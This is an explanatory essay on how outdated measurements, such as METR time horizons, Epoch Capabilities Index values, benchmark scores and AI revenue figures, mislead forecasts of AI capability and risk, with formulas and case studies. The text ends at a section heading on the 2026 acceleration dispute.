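# How outdated measurements mislead forecasts of AI capability and risk

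## What a forecast of AI capability or risk rests on

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability estimate what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasts of AI risk estimate how much harm those systems could cause, or help people cause. Governments use both kinds of forecast to plan laws and budgets, and companies use them to decide which safeguards a new system needs. Most of these forecasts start from the recorded result of a test of a particular system on a particular day. AI systems change quickly, so that result may no longer hold by the time someone acts on it.

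### From a test to a decision

Evaluators give an AI model a set of tasks and record a score. A forecaster uses that score, usually with the scores of older models, to predict capability or risk at a later date, either by extending a trend or by judgement. A minister, a regulator or the head of a company's safety team then acts on the forecast.

A much-cited example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it more often than not. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, that length was about 110 minutes. Across models since 2019, it had doubled roughly every seven months. Extending this trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for when models would reach tasks that take a person a working month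 (167 hours), with an 80% interval about two years wide. Repeating only "mid-2029" turns this into a point forecast, which gives one value or date without a range or probabilities.

The baseline figure is the latest known value, from which a forecaster starts, and the choice of baseline changes the forecast. A working month is about 91 times as long as o3's 110 minutes, so reaching it takes six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at the measured rate. A forecaster who starts from o3 therefore predicts the end of 2028, about half a year before the team's own estimate, because o3 is above the fitted line and the team's forecast follows the line.

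Other forecasts rest on judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for policymakers that over 100 experts helped to produce, cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. These judgements also depend on measurement, since respondents need some idea of how fast AI has moved so far.

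*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, also covers prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power. Language models largely drafted its text under human direction. The review advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to decide in advance which observations would make them reassess. One example is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Planners can use such a trigger without predicting a date, but someone still has to test the systems soon enough for the results to be useful.

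### Lag and staleness

The lag is the time between the date of a measurement and the date of the decision that uses it. Part of it builds up before results are published. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can follow much later. The May 2026 version of the page listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, without a value. Large reviews add further delay. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025 and released their report in February 2026, so a ministry that consults it in October 2026 is using evidence more than ten months old, based on tests that are older still.

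A measurement is stale when conditions have changed since it was made and it no longer describes what the decision depends on. A long lag alone does not make it stale. In spring 2025, METR put GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at tasks of two seconds and o3 at tasks of 110 minutes. The GPT-2 figure is still useful for drawing the trend since 2019 on the same set of tasks, because GPT-2 has not changed. The o3 figure went stale in under four months for anyone who wanted to know what the best public model could do, because METR added GPT-5, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on 6 August 2025. The o3 figure was still good for a firm that went on using o3 in the same way.

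### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or an automatic check, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

A percentage score on a benchmark is easy to understand but hard to extrapolate, because it cannot rise above 100%. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Researchers then write a harder test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so forecasters have many short trend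 lines instead of one long one. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two ways around this problem.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and others take many hours. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, for example, takes about eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the length themselves. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a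 success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve to those successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and the fit gives h and β for each model. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of h / 4^(1/β).

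Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Suppose the factor is five, which makes β about 0.86, and take a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Its 80% horizon is then 22 minutes. On the fitted curve, its chance of success is about 63% on a one-hour task and about 34% on a four-hour task. Two people can therefore correctly report "the time horizon" of the same model and differ by a factor of five, if one uses the 50% threshold and the other uses the 80% threshold.

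A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own. METR notes that AI agents (models that act through software tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, closer to a newly hired contractor than to someone who knows the project.

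The value also depends on the shape of the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on a discussion forum, uses the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, give or take 15 points, which would suggest a horizon above an hour. But it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The critique objects to drawing sweeping conclusions from just 14 samples. This objection is sound for a single model's value but weaker for the trend, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks moves the estimates for all models in the same direction. That is why Kwa and colleagues place more confidence in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

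### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many existing benchmarks into one scale and needs no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

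A computer searches for the values of C and D that best reproduce all the recorded scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method works because different models were given some of the same tests. If an old model was given an easy test and a medium one, and a new model was given the medium test and a hard one, the computer can use their scores on the medium test to place all three tests and both models on a single scale.

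Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model's ECI value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another model's. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. As of June 2026, Epoch AI described the index as drawing on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to receive a value.

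Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number simplifies capability. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The method fits all the data jointly, so new results can slightly shift the index values of old models even if nobody has retested them. This matters to anyone who uses the index as a baseline.

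### Risk levels

Forecasting risk often requires choosing a risk level, which is a band of dangerous capability that a developer defines in advance and ties to particular safeguards. Developers set out these levels in frontier AI safety frameworks, which explain what precautions a company intends to take as its models become more powerful. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, mostly without being legally required to.

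Test scores inform the choice of a level but do not determine it. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An outdated score does no harm when a model is well inside its level, but it can put a model near the edge under the wrong safeguards.

### What can change before the decision

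The two-year interval that Kwa and colleagues put around their date covers noise in the data and some choices of method. It leaves out later changes in the trend and the question of whether the results carry over to real work, although the team attributes most of its uncertainty to those two. Between a measurement and a decision, five things can change:

- The level reached by the best models: a newer model can do more than the one that evaluators tested.
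- The pace of progress: growth speeds up or slows down, and a forecast at the old rate misses by more each month.
- The test: its makers revise the tasks or the scoring, or the best models saturate it.
- The setup in which people use the model: more computing time, better tools or better instructions get more out of the same model.
- The link from score to real effect: the same score comes to stand for a different amount of useful work, or of harm.

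Reviews of the field are exposed to all five. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated account of what AI can do, and they call the existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". The first edition of their report, published in January 2025, needed an update before the second was due. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A research review, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is labelled "a snapshot with a stated expiry", and some of its material went out of date before publication. While it was being written, people's lead over AI narrowed or vanished on several tasks where studies from 2023 and 2024 had found them ahead.

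## How error grows with the age of a measurement

The simplest mistake a forecaster can make with an old measurement is to treat it as the present value. The size of the error depends on the lag and on how fast the quantity grows. If a quantity doubles every T months and the latest measurement is L months old, the quantity has doubled L/T times since then. The old value is therefore too low by a factor of

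2^(L/T)

| Lag | Factor if the quantity doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |

Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of seven months for time horizons since 2019, and four months represents a faster pace. The formula also gives the age at which a measurement's error exceeds what a planner can accept. If a planner can accept a value 20% below the true level, which is then 1.25 times the measured value, the measurement stays usable for T × log₂(1.25) months, where T is the doubling time. That is a little over two months at the slower pace and under six weeks at the faster one.

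Progress at the frontier comes in steps, because the best available value changes only when someone tests a better model. Suppose the doubling time is four months and a new best model arrives every two months. Each arrival raises the value by a factor of 1.4. The latest figure is correct the day before an arrival and too low by a factor of 1.4 the day after. The formula is therefore right on average but can be off by a whole step on any given date.

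### How old the measurements in use are

Lags of a year or more are common in published research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 medical studies and measures the time between the release of the newest model family a study names and the study's publication. By the second quarter of 2026, the mean lag was 6.08 quarters, or about 18 months. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold in that time.

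The medical lag has also been growing, by about 0.3 quarters per quarter. Researchers did move to newer models, but too slowly to keep the lag steady. If they had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023, the lag would have reached almost 11 quarters. The models in randomised controlled trials were 2.81 generations behind the frontier, compared with 1.73 for those in preprints, so a reader who trusts only the strongest study design sees results for some of the oldest models.

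*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 hand-picked publications, found shorter lags, with the newest model in each typically about nine months old at publication. Evidence should not be judged by age alone, according to the audit. A benchmark result can mislead after 20 days if it leaves out the harness, the software that gives the model tools and repeated attempts.

Time since release is a rough measure, because models released on the same day can differ widely in capability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. It compares the best model in each of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. In the index's early days, five points corresponded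 roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the median gap is about two doublings, or a factor of four.

That estimate relies on assumed test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text state when the researchers ran the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that give a date and whose model has an index value, the median gap was 3.52 points, or a factor of about 1.6. Researchers who record the date may also adopt new models sooner, so this smaller gap may not hold for the other papers. Part of the gap is unrelated to age, because some teams tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already on sale.

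An old result does not mislead a reader who knows which model it describes. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, which encourages readers to assume the result is current. The researchers did not repeat any tests, and a newer model might have failed some of them too.

### Extending the trend

A forecaster can avoid most of this error by moving the old value forward at the measured growth rate. The remaining error is easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one unit. Its variance is

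m² + σ²L + s²L²

Here m is the noise in the baseline measurement, σ is the size of the random monthly shocks that push progress above or below its trend, and s is the uncertainty about the growth rate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the two terms that contain L. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, measured yearly. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant rate μ plus a random shock. A forecaster who estimates the rate as μ̂ and looks L years ahead will miss by

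L × (μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next L shocks

The shocks are independent and each has variance σ², so their sum has variance σ²L. The error in the rate has variance s², and multiplying that error by L gives a variance of s²L². If the forecaster takes the rate from the average of n past yearly changes, s² equals σ²/n. Farmer and Lafond do not include a separate term for measurement noise. AI forecasts need one because the baseline often comes from a single model's results on a modest number of tasks.

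To see how the balance shifts, suppose a time horizon doubles about every four months, or 0.25 doublings a month. Let m be 0.4 doublings, σ 0.1 doublings, and s 0.05 doublings a month, so the true doubling time is probably between 3.3 and 5 months.

| Lag | m² | σ²L | s²L² | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
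| 12 months | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| 24 months | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 2.6 |

Shocks in different months partly cancel, but a wrong growth rate pushes the forecast in the same direction every month. Doubling the lag therefore doubles σ²L but quadruples s²L². In this example, the growth-rate term exceeds the other two combined after a little over ten months. A perfectly precise test, with m at zero, would cut the typical error from a factor of 1.4 to 1.2 at three months, but only from 2.6 to 2.5 at two years. For that longer lag, better knowledge of the growth rate would help far more.

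The formula adds the variances as if the errors were independent, so it slightly understates the total error. The latest measurement is often both the starting point of the forecast and the last point used to fit the trend. If it is too high by chance, the forecaster starts too high and also extrapolates too steeply.

Even so, extending the trend is much more accurate than a persistence forecast, which assumes the latest value will stay the same. In the example, persistence would be too low by a factor of 8 after 12 months, while the extended trend would typically be off by a factor of 1.7. Persistence is more accurate only when the growth rate is smaller than the uncertainty about it, because guessing a slope then adds more error than assuming none.

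Farmer and Lafond tested their version on past data for 53 technologies, which they selected from 66 because their costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to carry over into the following year, so they cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Longer histories reduced the errors, as they should if the growth rate is the main unknown.

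Their model also bears on where a forecast should start. The latest value is the right starting point if shocks last, but the fitted line is better if they fade. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range. This favours starting the working-month forecast from o3 rather than from the line. The case is weaker for AI because some of o3's lead over the line may be measurement noise, which does not last. The cost data also come from chemicals, energy and hardware, often over decades, whereas the time-horizon series begins in 2019.

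### The same model on newer material

A firm that keeps using the same model can rely on an old test result only while the material it gives the model also stays much the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied what happens when this material changes by keeping each model fixed and varying the date of the test material.

The study used 12 datasets of dated items from 1999 to 2025, including patents, court decisions, biomedical papers, news articles and reports of software vulnerabilities. It tested 13 open models from four families and counted the six Qwen3 models among them a second time with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 19. The researchers scored every model separately on each year's items and, for ten of the datasets, on each month's. They then used a model's score from one period to predict its score in a later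 one. For example, a three-year-old evaluation for patents from 2024 is the model's score on patents from 2021.

Prediction error rose steadily with the age of the evaluation, over gaps of both one to eight years and one to 48 months, and there was no age at which old scores suddenly became useless. The largest errors grew most. Over 48 months, the error that only one prediction in ten exceeds rose by 2.5 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and both did better on questions about more recent news but worse at matching scientific citations from more recent papers. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for age by subtracting a fixed amount from every old score.

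The errors were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows over time. The team used public results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. After they merged related versions of the same model, a one-month-old evaluation missed the next month's score by 8.2 percentage points on average, and a 12-month-old one missed it by 18.7. The gap between these two errors was still about eight points when the team drew 32 problems from each month, so uneven numbers of problems do not explain it.

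Benchmarks usually average all their items, regardless of date. Thomas and colleagues compared this practice with persistence and several time-series forecasting methods, including a straight-line trend and Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model. The table gives each method's average error in predicting the next period, in percentage points.

| Method | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
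|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Persistence had 35% less error than the pooled average on yearly scores, 20% less on monthly scores and 45% less on LiveCodeBench. A model may have seen the older programming problems during training, which would inflate its early scores, but persistence still had 39% less error when the team used only problems dated after each model's training data ended. The straight-line forecast did worse than persistence on yearly scores, as expected when a fixed model's scores have little lasting trend and the fitted slope is mostly noise.

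Pooling can also lead a user to choose the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct ranked first by pooled average in all 11 forecast years, but a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the best in ten of them. On monthly scores, however, persistence identified the best model less often than the pooled average did, even though its errors were smaller. Most of its advantage came from reducing errors common to all the models, which does not change their order.

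All these experiments keep the model fixed while the data change. They do not measure how quickly the best available model improves on an old test result, which is the problem the formula 2^(L/T) describes. The average errors on the 12 datasets are two or three percentage points, which is small compared with a factor of eight. An organisation that keeps its model only has to account for changes in the data, while one that wants to know what the newest models can do on current material also has to account for improvements in the models.

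### An old baseline in a revenue forecast

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, shows how an old baseline can affect a forecast of a fast-growing quantity. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked its readers and contacts to forecast several indicators for the end of 2025. For one of these, 317 people forecast the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

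*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) lists background revenue figures of $3.6 billion for OpenAI (reported in August 2024), $1 billion for Anthropic (projected for the end of that year) and $0.1 billion for xAI, for a total of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI later put the true total at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, including $5.5 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was only four months old by then, but revenue that grows from $3.6 billion to $5.5 billion in four months is doubling every six and a half months.

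The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. Suppose forecasters took the $4.7 billion as current and multiplied it by the growth they expected. They then expected growth by a factor of 3.4, whereas revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.75. The miss splits into two factors:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4)

or 1.90 = 1.36 × 1.40. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each factor has a share of the total. The old baseline accounts for about 48% of the miss and the underestimate of growth for about 52%. With the correct baseline and the same expected growth, the median would have been about $21.8 billion.

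Epoch AI gives less weight to the baseline. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, and even tripling the correct $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Those explanations also cast doubt on the assumption behind the 48%. A forecaster who noticed the August date and applied growth of 2.5 times a year over the 16 months to December 2025 would also arrive at $16 billion. The same growth rate gives the correct $6.4 billion for the end of 2024, so that forecaster's whole error would come from underestimating later growth. The survey does not show how many forecasters dated the figure properly, so the baseline's share of the error could be anywhere from nothing to about half.

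Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which would lower their forecasts. Epoch AI considers this a minor factor. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the rest were vague.

The forecasting site Metaculus (2025) asked nine people the same question in February 2025. Their median was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The outcome was above that range too. Nine people are too few to prove much, but AI Digest's respondents were not the only ones who forecast too low.

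An outdated baseline shifts a forecaster's whole range. In the AI Digest survey, 111 people gave a valid 80% interval for revenue, and only 58% of those intervals contained the outcome. More of them would have contained it if they had been wider, or if they had been the same width around a newer starting value.

Revenue figures have since begun to go out of date faster. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. A forecast made that August from the year-end figure would have started too low by a factor of 3.5.

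### A baseline that doubled during the survey

The latest figure a forecaster can find may already be out of date. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. In spring 2026, a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public had a similar problem with the time horizon.

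The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

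The best published value had more than doubled in 18 days. With more than seven months of the year left, it had passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within 10% of the experts' median. Given how long its evaluations take, METR must have been testing the model while people were still answering from the old baseline, or even earlier. Some of the jump may be noise, because the value is for a single model. Noise would matter less if the survey had asked for a growth rate as well as a level.

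The experts' forecast looks cautious mainly because of its starting value. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same pace that Kwa and colleagues found for the years since 2019. If the new value of 3.1 hours grows at that pace from 8 May, it reaches about 6.6 hours by the end of the year. The newer baseline nearly doubles the forecast without any change in the expected rate of progress.

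## When the pace of progress changes

Extending a trend corrects an old measurement only if the trend continues. The variance formula for an extended trend assumes a constant but unknown growth rate, so every extra year of history improves the estimate. When the rate changes, the older data describe conditions that no longer hold, and including them can make the forecast worse.

### Structural breaks

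A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. In work from the 1990s onwards, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most large, persistent errors in economic forecasts to structural breaks rather than to poorly chosen variables or imprecise estimates. A model that fits decades of past data almost perfectly can still fail the next year if a break occurs, because the fit only shows that the model agrees with data from before the break.

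On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line. Suppose that at some date the line jumps by δ doublings and its slope rises by Δ doublings a month. A forecaster who keeps extending the old line will be too low, k months after the break, by

δ + Δ × k doublings

If a company trains an unusually large model that lifts the best horizon by one doubling, and growth then returns to its old rate, δ is 1 and Δ is 0. The old line is too low by a factor of two at every later date. If the doubling time instead falls from seven months to four, with no jump, growth rises from 0.143 to 0.25 doublings a month, and Δ is 0.107. The old line is then too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 5.9 after two.

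Restarting the forecast from the latest value corrects the error caused by a sudden jump. If the growth rate has changed, however, restarting removes only the error that has built up so far, and the forecast immediately starts to fall behind again. Clements and Hendry found that after a structural break, simple methods that adapt quickly often forecast better than models that fit past data more closely.

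AI has had few clear breaks in trend. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies two. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons did so around 2024, when companies started to let models compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to each measure and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. A curve that can bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so only its predictions of unseen data can be evidence for it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step.

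### Telling a recent break from noise

A change in growth rate is hard to see at first. In the example above, the horizon gains an extra 0.107 doublings a month. If a single measurement is typically off by 0.4 doublings, the horizon takes almost four months to move further than that from the old line. Suppose a new best model arrives every two months, and the forecaster knows both the old line and the exact date of the break. After six months and three new models, the estimated change in slope is about twice its standard error, which many researchers would accept as evidence. By then the old line underestimates the horizon by a factor of 1.6.

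Forecasters don't know when the pace of progress changed. They look for a break after a surprising result, and if they try enough dates, they will find one even in a series that has none. The choice of date can also greatly change the estimated speedup, as it did when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from internal and external benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, reports the company's estimates for two possible break dates. With the break at the release of Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. A later break leaves fewer models for estimating the new slope, so one high score can determine almost all of it.

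Growth in a total can also speed up when none of its parts is growing faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one firm has revenue of 5.5 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.5-fold in the first year, 5.7-fold in the second and 7.4-fold in the third, although neither firm's growth rate changes. Growth in the total then levels off at tenfold, so a forecast that assumes it will keep speeding up will be too high.

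### Three doubling times from one table

Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, rather than every seven. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster figure, so it was fairly speculative. In January 2026 METR confirmed the faster pace with Time Horizon 1.1, a revised measurement that included more long tasks and dropped some flawed ones.

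The revision gives a different doubling time for each starting year. Its value for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, is 320 minutes. The table shows that value projected forward at each rate.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | After 180 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196.5 days | 10 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 14 hours | 37 hours |
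| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 22 hours | 93 hours |

All three forecasts use the same tests, baseline and formula, but the highest is 2.2 times the lowest after six months and 4.8 times the lowest after a year. Someone who reports only one of them is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a break did or did not occur.

The 180 days ended in late May 2026. Earlier that month, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Taken at face value, this estimate is above the first two forecasts, but it cannot show whether the 22-hour forecast was right.

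A shorter window of data gives a less precise estimate of the growth rate. With a new model every two months and a measurement error of 0.4 doublings, a two-year window estimates the rate to within about 0.015 doublings a month, and a one-year window only to within 0.038. If the true doubling time is four months, the one-year estimate will typically fall between 3.5 and 4.7 months even when nothing has changed. A forecaster using the shorter window may therefore mistake a few good or bad models for a trend, but the longer window may include data from conditions that no longer hold. A forecaster who cannot tell which risk is greater can publish results for both windows.

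Estimates of the rate of progress can also go out of date quickly, as they have in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened this to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded the faster trend. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. A ministry that planned its defences around the first estimate would have needed to revise them within the year.

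### A forecast that aged in seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published her predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She started from Opus 4.5, which METR then put at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised because recent growth might have been faster.

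Her median implies a doubling time of about five months. The 88.6-day doubling time in METR's revision, published two weeks later, would have given about 75 hours, well above her 80th percentile. Her range allowed for some acceleration, but less than the most recent data showed.

By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after its predecessor. In her follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the time horizon of AI agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

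The new value was weak evidence of a faster rate because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by two and a half months gives about 7 hours at the slowest rate in METR's table and just under 10 at the fastest, both within that interval. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at the 50% threshold and on it or slightly below at the 80% threshold. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this one score still did much to create an impression of accelerating progress, because it was twice the estimate from two months earlier for GPT-5.2, the previous leader.

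Cotra had a stronger reason to raise the level of her forecast. Starting from 12 hours in February, even a seven-month doubling time gives about 32 hours by the end of the year. Her forecast of 24 hours would look generous only if the starting value were near the bottom of the interval. She also looked at the tasks. METR's collection had 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Outside that collection, AI agents had worked from very precise specifications to write a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

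Cotra's step from 32 hours to more than 100 depends on the faster rate and on an argument about long tasks. Large projects usually split into smaller pieces, so an agent that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage a project of any size. The time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts that splitting projects will work fully, because people who divide up a large project still need to understand the whole.

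### An old rate inside a long-range model

Cotra's earlier work shows how a wrong growth rate distorts a forecast over decades. Her 2020 Bio Anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches human abilities, using several comparisons with biology, including the human brain. It then forecast when effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would reach that amount. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

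Astral Codex Ten concludes that most of the model has held up and that its main error was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra based that rate largely on one study of image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. In that period, the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. She suspected that progress towards much more general systems would be slower, so she lowered the rate to roughly 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated the rate for advanced AI at threefold a year.

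John Crox's 2025 review of a related model found that forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that shortfall on a logarithmic scale. If the gap in 2020 was a factor of a trillion, it would close in about 22 years at the expected rate and in under 12 at the actual one. When Crox put the newer figures into the related model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

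The age of the data was only part of the problem. Without Cotra's downward adjustment, the old study's rate would still have given about 18 years. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the possible improvements. A study of the same task with newer data might have been just as misleading.

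Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the model, yet the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the report for treating such rates as fixed single values rather than distributions that change over time. A model with a fixed rate cannot account for a change in the pace of progress, so its range of dates is too narrow even if its best guess is reasonable.

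### The dispute over acceleration in 2026

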